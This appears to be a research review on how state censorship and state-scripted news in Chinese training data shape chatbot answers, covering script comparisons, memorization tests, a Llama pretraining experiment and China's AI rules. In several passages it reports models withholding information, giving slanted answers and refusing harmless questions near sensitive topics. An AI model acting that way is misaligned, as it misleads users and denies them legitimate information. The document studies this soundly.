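$$(\text{Simplified}_{\text{sensitive}}-\text{Traditional}_{\text{sensitive}})-(\text{Simplified}_{\text{nouns}}-\text{Traditional}_{\text{nouns}}).$$

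Suppose the classifier flags 60% of Simplified and 50% of Traditional answers about sensitive subjects, and 45% and 40% of those about nouns. The gap is ten points for sensitive subjects and five for nouns, so only the extra five points could be due to censorship. This test would also assess results marked "nouns too" more fairly, since some of them may be much larger for sensitive subjects.

The ten answers to each question resemble each other, but the tests for refusals and classifier labels treat them as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Many results are strong enough that they would probably survive a correction, but GPT-4o's embedding result might not, because its p-value is 0.03 even without one.

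### Refusals in the unexpected direction

Most of the seven models refused requests more often in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified. If they refused to discuss censored subjects because of what they had read in Simplified Chinese, they should have refused more often in Simplified. Together, the models refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference, with 4,392 refusals in Traditional and 2,665 in Simplified. Only two models refused more in Simplified: GPT-4o, with 726 refusals in Simplified and 524 in Traditional, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 905 in Simplified and 677 in Traditional.

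Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in refusals in either direction as potential evidence, because developers might have trained a model's safety behaviour differently in the two scripts. Developers may well have done so, but the difference would then come from tuning rather than from sanitized content in the pretraining corpus. The largest group of refusals concerned sexual terms, which developers outside China have their own reasons to restrict. The refusal results are therefore poor evidence for the study's main claim.

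The search for phrases also counts some gaps in knowledge as refusals, since a model with no training data about a person may begin its answer with "I'm sorry". This could have happened often, because many of the 500 political prisoners on the list are obscure.

One refusal result looks like an error. When Llama was asked in English, the reported p-value for the difference in refusals is about $10^{-92}$, even though the counts were close, at 178 and 161. The calculation probably included answers that were not in Chinese characters. Llama gave 975 of these when told to use Traditional characters, many of them in Chinese spelled with Latin letters, and only 22 when told to use Simplified.

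### What CensorshipDetector recognises

CensorshipDetector correctly classified 99.98% of the encyclopedia articles it had not seen before. Censorship alone can't explain this score, because most encyclopedia entries are about uncontroversial subjects such as villages, beetles and football players. The classifier must also have learned how Baike and Wikipedia differ in layout, phrasing and vocabulary.

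Its 91% accuracy on news suggests that it learned something more general than encyclopedia style. But the *New York Times* and Chinese state media differ in much besides censorship, including subjects and house style, so a program that recognised mainland official prose would pass this test without detecting censorship. Converting Traditional characters to Simplified also leaves Taiwanese words in place, so regional vocabulary could still influence the score.

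The Claude results add to the doubt. For requests in Chinese, the classifier labelled almost none of either Claude model's Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of their Traditional ones. The classifier was more likely reacting to some feature of Claude's style than detecting heavier censorship in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The study records these results as "no evidence" because it tested them for a difference in only one direction, although it would have counted a reversed difference in refusals.

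The control nouns help with part of the objection. If the classifier responded only to style or regional vocabulary, it should also have labeled more Simplified than Traditional answers about the nouns "censored" for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. It did not, so something about the sensitive subjects made the difference. But the nouns cannot control for political opinion, because people in Taipei and Shanghai rarely disagree about ordinary things. The results for these three models are therefore good evidence that the script affects answers on sensitive subjects, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason.

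### Censored sites in Common Crawl

Ahmed and colleagues also checked whether sanitized content reaches the data that developers use. They searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found pages from all but one. The missing domain was the Macao government's website, according to Ahmed and Knockel.

A developer who uses Common Crawl without removing these sites will therefore train on some sanitized content. The search doesn't show how much, because a single page was enough for a domain to count. It also doesn't measure erasure, which would require knowing what is missing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not published their training data for the models in the study, so the link between these sites and the answers is an inference.

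### Repeating the comparison on models of 2026

All seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the full study on newer ones. The closest repetition is *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), which is about Taiwan. Ko tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from a Chinese developer, both in heavily compressed versions that run on a personal computer. In an earlier study, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko had used only Traditional characters and predicted that Simplified ones would draw answers closer to Beijing's position.

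Ko wrote pairs of opposing statements, some adapted from other researchers, and asked the models whether each statement was true. Sixteen pairs concerned Taiwan's status, three the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and three other countries. A program converted the Traditional text to Simplified character by character, so both versions kept the same words. The score for a pair is

$$d=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Taiwan's position})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Beijing's position}).$$

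For 1989, the statements on Taiwan's side match the documented record. For the other countries, one statement is true and the other is false. A model scores 0.7 if it has a 90% chance of answering yes to "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China" and a 20% chance of answering yes to the opposite statement. The table shows the average scores.

| Model and subject | Traditional | Simplified | English |
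|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Taiwan's status | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Bolt, Tiananmen 1989 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Bolt, other countries | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, Taiwan's status | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, Tiananmen 1989 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, other countries | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Bolt accepted the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Across the 16 pairs, its average difference between scripts was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.73. Qwen's was 0.29. The differences for 1989 were smaller, at 0.13 and 0.10, but they rest on only three pairs.

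Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and chose which answers count as positive. That choice affects whether a score looks good or bad, but swapping the two sides would not change the size of the difference between scripts. The control questions, such as whether Japan is a country, are a more serious weakness. Both models answered almost all of them correctly. Questions this easy rule out a general failure to understand Simplified Chinese, but they are unlikely to reveal a small difference between scripts.

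Similar findings exist for other models. Ko cites Hsiao (2026), where commercial models moved towards Beijing's position when the same statement was in Simplified characters. In another benchmark, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, passed all ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional and only one in Simplified. That benchmark may exaggerate the difference, because it scores answers by keyword and Ko found that it often fails answers that merely report or deny Beijing's claim.

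Ko also counted text in the two scripts, which is more informative about training data than a search for domains. Of 740,000 Chinese documents sampled at random from FineWeb2, 85% were in Simplified characters. Terms typical of Beijing's view appeared in 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mention Taiwan, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. The gap was almost as large on generic domains such as .com, so it does not depend on pages with a Chinese or Taiwanese address.

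These counts suggest a possible source of the slant. If most Simplified text in a model's training data describes Taiwan in Beijing's terms, the model may use the script as a cue. But the counts can't show how much of that text reflects censorship, official publishing or the sincere views of mainland writers, and FineWeb2 is not the training data of either model. A slant could also have entered through Bolt's later training, in which NVIDIA used some data generated by Chinese models.

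One of Ko's open questions was about Xinjiang, but the paper gives no separate result for it. *Model Audit* covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but compares Chinese with English, not Simplified with Traditional Chinese. It is unclear whether today's chatbots still describe the Uyghurs differently in the two scripts, but a few hundred requests would be enough to find out.

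## State-scripted news in training data

Ko found Beijing's terms for Taiwan in much of the Simplified Chinese web, but could not tell from those counts whether the terms came from official publishing or reflected the views of ordinary writers. Waight and colleagues started with newspaper articles known to follow a government script. Their paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, combines six studies, from a search of open training data to a comparison of 37 countries. Two of its seven authors, Yang and Roberts, had earlier compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia. The studies concern political leaders, institutions and systems of government rather than minorities, though a few details bear on minorities.

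The paper uses "state-coordinated media" for news that a government scripts or selects, wherever it appears. The team built two collections. One has 530,694 articles that Chinese party and commercial newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022 on instructions from the central government. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had identified these among about 10 million articles by predicting which ones followed a script, so some were probably included by mistake. The other collection has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. After the team removed duplicates, about 622,000 articles remained in total.

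### Finding the scripts in CulturaX

The team searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has 189.5 million documents. A program split every document into words and listed all its sequences of five consecutive words. It then compared each list with those of the state-coordinated articles, using cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the score is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{sequences found in both}}{\sqrt{\text{sequences in the page}\times\text{sequences in the article}}}.$$

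A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. For example, a page with 400 sequences matches an article with 100 if they share 40. Longer pages score lower for the same overlap, so a page with 10,000 sequences that reprints the whole article scores only 0.1 and does not count as a match.

To choose the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied from the other, or both from a third source. One assistant found copying in 85.6% of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and the other found it in 94.8%. Most matching web pages mixed official passages with other material rather than simply reprinting a document, and these pages often had no single subject.

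The matching documents numbered 3.1 million, or 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX. The paper notes that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it counts matching text copied anywhere on the web but only those Wikipedia pages hosted on Wikipedia itself. The team also ran a fairer test, matching the text of about 746,000 Wikipedia articles in the same way.

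| Documents in Chinese CulturaX | Share |
|---|---|
| Match state-coordinated media | 1.64% |
| Match the text of a Chinese Wikipedia article | 0.13% |
| Come from a Chinese government or court address | 1.65% |
| Come from Chinese Wikipedia's address | 0.04% |

By the fairer test, official news text is about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text, which is still a lot.

The share was much higher for political subjects. Between 3.3% and 24% of documents matched, depending on which of the leaders or institutions on the team's list they mentioned. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's website, reports the highest rate for documents about plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents that mention football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A model trained on CulturaX will therefore get only a small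 part of its Chinese text from state scripts, but a substantial part of its text about plenums.

The two collections cover only some of the ways the state shapes the news, so the true share is probably higher. More documents matched when the team used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and about 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, and the difference between political and other subjects remained.

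### Where the matching pages come from

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a government site or one of the 3,383 mainland news sites on a commercial list, compared with 7.6% of all documents in Chinese CulturaX. The real shares may be somewhat higher, since the list cannot include every outlet. But most of the official text evidently reaches the corpus through other sites, so a developer who excluded every known official site would still leave most of it in.

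The site with the most matches, 4,059, belongs to the party's Beijing committee, and Xinhua is second. The top ten also include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. A news site owned by the city government of Urumqi, in Xinjiang, is sixth, with 1,771 matches. Its pages may not be about Uyghurs, since local outlets also have to carry national scripts. Together, the ten sites account for less than 1% of the 3.1 million matches.

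Waight and colleagues suggest that scripted text enters training data in two ways. A crawler may fetch pages from an outlet that had to print the script. More often, they think, standard official phrases spread through Chinese websites without anyone ordering each page. A local hospital, for example, would routinely use such phrases when reporting on its Communist Party meeting. A match is therefore good evidence that a page contains official wording, but not that the government commissioned the page. An article that quoted a long official statement to criticise it would also match.

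Censors can also raise the match rate by deleting other pages on a subject, which leaves official wording with a larger share of what remains. The search of CulturaX therefore does not show whether a high match rate comes from the state flooding the web with its own text or from censors removing other pages.

### Testing commercial models for memorized phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of it in their models. A language model can sometimes reproduce a passage that appeared many times in its training data. From the two collections, the team picked the 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other web text. It also picked about 1,000 sequences typical of the rest of Chinese CulturaX. The team then gave five models the first ten words of each sequence and asked them to continue it.

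The model's continuation counted as memorized if its edit distance from the real one, divided by the length of the longer text, was under 0.4. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. When both are 20 characters long, the threshold allows up to seven changes.

The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. A stricter limit of 0.2 roughly halved the rates. One phrase that a model completed without error lists the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds", slogans from Xi's period.

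Slogans are formulaic, so a model might guess how one ends without having read any state news. The team tested this by measuring how predictable each phrase is in ordinary Chinese web text. For each ten-word opening, it collected all the continuations in a sample of 9.5 million documents and calculated their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of cases in which continuation $i$ follows. An opening that always continues the same way has an entropy of zero. This was true of 44% of the ordinary phrases but only 6.5% of the official ones. Many of the ordinary phrases were legal notices, such as the statement that a website does not necessarily endorse the articles it reposts, and those hardly vary. The official phrases were thus harder to guess, and the models still completed at least as many of them.

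But a model could have picked up the slogans from that hospital's website. To test whether the models had been trained on whole articles, the team took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half to complete. The models succeeded 50 times: Claude 3 Opus 26 times, GPT-3.5 Instruct 10, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude 3 Sonnet once. If every model was given every passage, that is 50 successes in about 32,000 attempts.

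The success rate is tiny, but the passages are long and specific. They include Xi's telegram of condolence after an aeroplane fire in Moscow and an announcement of a change in the central bank's interest rates. Such announcements appear on many sites, so the test cannot identify the page a model learned from. The results do make it very likely that all five models were trained on some scripted news, but memorization is a poor guide to how much.

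One passage, from an official text, touches on minorities. It credits the Chinese people with building a home where all ethnic groups live in harmony. The researchers supplied the half containing that line, and GPT-3.5 Instruct continued with the next part, about better schools, steadier jobs and higher incomes, so the passage was evidently in its training data. The test did not examine whether the model would repeat the claim about harmony when a user asks about Xinjiang.

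### Training a model on scripted news

A model may have been trained on official text without its answers changing. The third study is the only one in which the researchers controlled what a model was trained on. They continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. It had been trained on very little Chinese, so it was unlikely to have learned the scripts already.

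Three copies of the model each got a different set of Chinese text:

- scripted newspaper articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- documents from CulturaX, matched by length, from which the team had removed everything that resembled state-coordinated media

Training ran for 1,000 steps, with 64 pieces of text in each. To save computing power, the team used LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added parameters instead of all the model's own. The team saved a version of the model every 100 steps, or 6,400 pieces of text. It tuned each version, as well as the original Llama 2, on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that the models could answer questions.

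Each version then answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the training had no effect, each would win about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the new model won almost 80% of the comparisons. The win rate doesn't measure how much more favourable its answers were, because a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a glowing one. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, scripted news again had the largest effect.

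Training on any of the three sets of text made the model's answers about China more favourable. Scripted articles had the largest effect, but other newspaper articles and even ordinary Chinese web pages, without the official passages, had one too. Had the team trained only on scripted articles, it would have credited them with an effect that partly comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The effect of the scripting itself is the difference between the scripted articles and the other newspaper articles, since both came from newspapers under state control and covered broadly similar topics. The topics were as wide as "local politics", however, so the scripted articles may still have dealt more with leaders' speeches and less with, say, road repairs.

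Translations of two answers give an idea of the size of the changes. Each trained model had seen 64,000 examples.

| Model | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections in China fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Trained on CulturaX | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
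| Trained on other newspaper articles | No, it is a hybrid | Yes, but many rules are unfair and the government may influence results |
| Trained on scripted articles | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

Only the first question fits the general pattern. On the second, the model trained on ordinary web pages gave a more favourable answer than the one trained on newspapers, and that more favourable answer was false because China does not have competing parties. Single answers vary a lot, so the averages over 144 questions are better evidence than either example.

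Scripted news in Simplified Chinese also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, the same order as the number of tokens each shares with Simplified Chinese. English answers shifted a little. The shift in Traditional Chinese is another reason to think that comparisons of the two scripts, such as the one by Ahmed and colleagues, understate the influence of mainland text.

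The main result held with Llama 3.1 8B and with fewer added parameters. Tuning on Chinese instructions instead of English ones reduced the effect, so later training can hide some of what a model learned from the scripts.

One of the journal's anonymous referees objected that commercial models are trained on government text mixed with neutral and hostile material, while these models were given almost only government text. Waight and colleagues accepted that the experiment is only suggestive, but replied that official text makes up a large share of the training data on leaders and institutions. That share was 24% in the highest category. The experiment also added the scripts after all of Llama's earlier pretraining, and text added late in training tends to affect a model more. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and does so more than comparable news, but its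 80% figure should not be applied to ChatGPT.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models have absorbed state-coordinated media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team tested GPT-3.5 first, registering the experiment's design in advance. It asked 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries, each in both languages. The questions about China included whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress, China's legislature, is a rubber stamp.

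The team translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language. Nine research assistants who were fluent in Chinese and knew Chinese politics then chose the more favourable answer in each pair, without knowing which was originally in Chinese. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, where chance would give 50%.

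The assistants leaned towards the Chinese answer on most of the questions behind the 75% average. The strength of their preference varied between questions, but they didn't simply always prefer the Chinese answer on half and guess on the rest. On questions about other countries, they clearly favoured the Chinese answer on some and the English answer on others, and these roughly cancelled out to give the 52.8% average.

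A larger version had 828 questions about six countries, with a language model as the judge. It covered four commercial models.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Three research assistants labelled a random sample of the pairs to check the machine judge. The team used their majority votes to correct the estimates, which hardly changed. In both companies' model families, the more capable model had the larger difference between languages. Ahmed and colleagues had weak evidence when they advised users to prefer smaller models. These figures give that advice more support, although they cover only two pairs of models.

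The answers in Chinese were also often more favourable to Russia and North Korea. Questions about Britain and the United States produced no clear pattern across the models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model added for comparison, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, even when both models answered in Chinese.

### Questions from real users

The fifth study used questions from the public, because few people ask a chatbot whether the legislature is a rubber stamp. It took 822 Chinese messages to ChatGPT from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model tested was again more favourable in Chinese than in English. The paper shows the size of these differences only in a chart.

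The team also estimated how often such questions come up. It searched 122,958 Chinese conversations in WildChat for political words and read a sample of 1,003 that contained one. Only 98 were about Chinese politics, which suggests that about 2,100 conversations in the whole collection, or 1.7%, were. Nearly half of the 98 users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion.

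People who share their conversations with researchers may not be typical, but the essays they request still matter. A student who asks for 800 words on national rejuvenation, the party's term for China's return to greatness, probably wants official language, and the chatbot can supply it. If people then post such essays online, a later crawler may collect them.

### Thirty-seven countries

China could be a special case, so the last study covered 37 other countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official national language, so one government's control of the media should affect most of what people publish in that language. The team left out languages that GPT-4o translated poorly.

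Four models answered 4,941 questions about these countries, roughly 134 per country, in both the national language and English. A language model again judged which answer was more favourable. The team compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index of Reporters Without Borders, averaged over 2022 and 2023.

In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly more critical. As with the real users' questions, the paper plots the results without giving a single effect size. The evidence from heavily controlled media comes from ten of the 37 countries, six in the index's worst category and four in the next.

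The pattern held in most of the team's checks. It appeared with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, with Chinese for three of the four models, and with five other measures of media freedom or censorship. When the team asked about the United States in the same languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, so it does not simply reflect a friendlier tone in some languages.

The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to discuss politicians. The differences may also be smaller because the list of leaders included opposition members, and praise for them would not suggest government influence.

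These results are correlations between countries. Less free countries also differ from freer ones in wealth, in how much they publish online and in how patriotic their citizens' writing is. The paper notes that there is demand for bad news where newspapers compete, which would make answers in Danish or Norwegian more critical even if no state promoted favorable coverage of itself. Thirty-seven cases are too few to separate these causes. The study is best read as a check on the Chinese findings, which its results could have contradicted but did not.

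### Other explanations

Chinese answers were not consistently kinder to the British and American governments, which counts against the explanation that Chinese writing is simply warmer in tone. Chinese speakers may still write more favourably about China in particular, out of conviction or habit, and this is harder to rule out. The Llama experiment gives it some support, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable, but scripted news had a larger effect. Commercial models learn from a mixture of scripted news and ordinary writing, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much each contributes.

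The audits also measure only the difference between answers in two languages. If the Chinese answer about the legislature is friendlier than the English one, the Chinese answer may be slanted, the English one may be too harsh, or both. The team used a third language as a reference in the study of 37 countries, but not for China.

Tuning could also contribute, since companies may train their models more thoroughly in English, or a model may learn to give answers that match users' likely opinions. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their studies has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative. Their argument is reasonable, though it supports the claim that official text has some influence more strongly than it shows how large that influence is.

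In a supplementary test unrelated to propaganda, the researchers collected the official ages for 1,128 childhood vaccine doses in 59 countries, then asked three models for them in each country's main language. The models most often gave the American schedule. For doses that a country schedules differently from the United States, GPT-4o gave the national answer an estimated 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and 16.8% if it had 98%. Health ministries can thus influence a model in the same way as propaganda, by publishing most of the text on a subject in their language. This requires neither censorship nor any intention to influence AI, so a difference in a model's answers between languages is not by itself a sign of either.

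### Newer models

All the models with results in the paper are now old. The main tests ran between November 2023 and February 2025. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorization test, the Chinese-English comparison and the cross-country comparison on the newest models at the time of publication, and their website lets visitors explore the data. The paper includes no figures for those models, so readers can't tell from it whether the effects have grown or shrunk since GPT-4o.

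The difference between languages could also disappear while the influence remained. For example, if a company had its chatbot translate every question into English before answering, Chinese and English users would get the same answer, and these audits would miss any influence from official text in the training data.

### What the study means for minorities

The political keywords in the search of CulturaX are three leaders (Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Xi Jinping), the economy, and party and state bodies. Xinjiang, Tibet and ethnic policy are not among the keywords. The questions for Llama and the commercial models cover leaders, institutions and systems of government, and none mentions a minority. The messages from real users had to mention Xi or the party, so a few may have touched on Uyghurs or Tibetans, but the published examples do not.

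The results are therefore evidence about a pro-government slant, and they apply to minorities only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good for subjects on which the state issues scripts, and it would be easy to check by using the same program to count matches among pages that mention Xinjiang or Tibet. A rate near 24% would mean that models learn about the region largely in official wording, while a rate near 1.64% would suggest that any slant has another source.

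The study measures only the text that the state adds, because researchers can match a script to a web page but not to a page that no longer exists. Even the ordinary web pages in the Llama experiment came from an already censored web, and taking out the official passages did not restore the forum threads that censors had deleted. None of the three sets shows how a model would answer if it were trained on an uncensored Chinese web, so the experiment probably understates the combined effect of adding and deleting text.

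The comparison of countries also left out minority languages because it included only official national ones. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence where it produces a large share of the text on a subject, uses consistent phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Uyghur and Tibetan fit this description better than Chinese. Their speakers live mainly in China, the corpora hold little of either language, and what Zhang and colleagues could collect was mostly news. If the theory is right, a model that knows enough Uyghur to answer questions about Xinjiang should give more slanted answers in Uyghur than in Chinese, but the study did not test this.

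## Chatbots that lack information and chatbots that withhold it

When the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, journalists and researchers found that its model would not discuss the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). The model may have learned to refuse during tuning, which different tuning can remove, or its training text may have lacked the information, in which case filling the gap would take text that may no longer exist.

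Most research on this question covers censored political topics in general. The larger audits include few questions about minorities and give no separate results for them, so the evidence on Uyghurs, Tibetans and Xinjiang consists of scattered examples.

### How to tell a gap from a refusal

A simple way to check whether a chatbot lacks information or withholds it is to ask again in another language. SpeechMap, a public project that tests chatbots, did this in May 2025 with Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On topics critical of China, censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Perhaps tuning in the main languages had not fully carried over to Finnish.

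Chinese is not always the most restricted language, however. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes a test in which Qwen was asked the same question in Chinese, Danish and English, and the English answers contained the strongest attempts to redirect the user. One of them attributed negative opinions of China to "misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smearing". A model that gives no answer in any language may still contain the information, because developers can tune it to withhold answers in every language.

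Comparing versions of a model gives better evidence. If the model could continue a sentence about the camps before tuning but refuses to afterward, the tuning is responsible. Researchers can also compare a model they run on their own computers with the company's online service, which may add filters. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* made this comparison in 2024 with Qwen, Baichuan and DeepSeek, and the downloadable versions gave different answers from the state-approved Chinese services.

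Chatbot services sometimes send much of an answer to the user's device before withholding it. Ensafi and co-authors (2026) studied the data that five Chinese services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, send during a chat, and found that some answers were nearly complete when the service withdrew them. In those cases the model had the information, unless it was making the answer up.

Errors and refusals also tend to have different causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in one of the six official UN languages. A separate model compared the answers with Wikipedia and labelled 3.3% of them as refusals and 8.8% as hallucinations, meaning answers that did not match the person's article.

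Noels and colleagues sorted the refusals into error messages, preset messages that recur word for word, and refusals the model generated. They assume that the first two come from a filter outside the model and the third from tuning. They did not count hallucinations as censorship, because a company is unlikely to want its model to make things up. An invented biography is therefore better evidence that a model lacks information than that it is withholding it. In this collection, inventions were nearly three times as common as refusals.

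They also looked for what they call soft censorship, where a model describes a person but omits something that most other models mention. Like the word-embedding test on the two encyclopedias, this method would miss a thorough erasure, because no model would mention the lost facts. The study also included only people with Wikipedia articles in all six languages, which probably excludes most of those who ran Uyghur forums.

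Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions the camps and the answer does not, the model had the information and withheld it. The reasoning is less reliable evidence of why the model withheld it, since a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer.

### What China's rules demand

China regulates both what a chatbot may answer and what it may learn from. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" (translation from Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). It also prohibits content that harms the nation's image or content "inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability". The internet office in Xinjiang used similar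 language in 2016, when it closed two Uyghur websites for harming ethnic unity. A chatbot's accurate description of the camps could break several of these rules.

The Measures also make companies responsible for ensuring that their training data is lawful. Companies must screen for illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study by CEIAS, a European think tank that specialises in Asia. Companies that break the rules face penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

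Article 2 exempts research and products not offered to the public in mainland China, so Article 4 may not apply to a downloadable model for users abroad. Such models refuse anyway, perhaps because one model is easier for a company to maintain than two.

A later security standard, first issued as a technical document in 2024 and made a national standard in 2025, requires developers to check a sample of a source before collecting text from it. They may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. If an assessor considered 600 of the 10,000 threads on a minority-language forum separatist, the developer would have to leave out the other 9,400 as well, even if they were about football, recipes and exams. A limit aimed at political content could therefore keep a community's everyday writing out of a model.

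The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The 5% limit is meant to stop companies from making their chatbots refuse everything remotely political. CEIAS points out that a model can stay within this limit and still refuse many harmless questions close to sensitive subjects. If 20 out of 500 acceptable questions were about Tibetan or Uyghur culture, a model could refuse all 20, answer the rest, and pass with a refusal rate of 4%.

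Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The lists are secret, but CEIAS thinks they most likely include Xinjiang and Tibet. If so, a question about Xinjiang's melons might trigger the same filter as one about its camps. Pan and Xu got a similar refusal when they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect the reason was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

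The regulator is also concerned with training data. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and had adopted strict standards for crawling the web. Regulation may therefore cause a Chinese model both to lack information on a subject and to refuse to discuss it.

Outsiders can rarely check which text a company left out of its training data. Alibaba has disclosed that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires its data.

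### Nine models and 145 political questions

Pan and Xu made the most careful comparison of Chinese models with others. They drew their 145 questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the authorities had blocked individually. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order.

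The Chinese models were Baichuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The others were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2. All were 2023 models except DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which the team tested in 2025. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other models refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never did. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

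The results for accuracy are less clear. DeepSeek was completely inaccurate about 22% of the time. The rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the 6 to 10% range of the models from outside China. But Baichuan answered just 40% of the questions. If these rates are shares of all responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers Baichuan gave and about a third of those DeepSeek gave were completely wrong.

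Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccurate answer. In some, the model disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China described him that way. Other answers left out the main point, such as one about internet censorship that mentioned only managing the internet "in accordance with the law". Others were made up, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

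Pan and Xu treat all three as signs of censorship, whereas Noels and colleagues would have discarded the answer about Liu as a hallucination. The first two replies read like the result of tuning, or of a great deal of official text. The third looks more like a gap in the model's knowledge, because a company that wants silence about Liu has no reason to make its model say he had a career in Japan. Censorship may still have caused the gap by removing Liu from the Chinese web before the model was trained. Pan and Xu would then be right to count the answer as censorship, but of the training text rather than the model.

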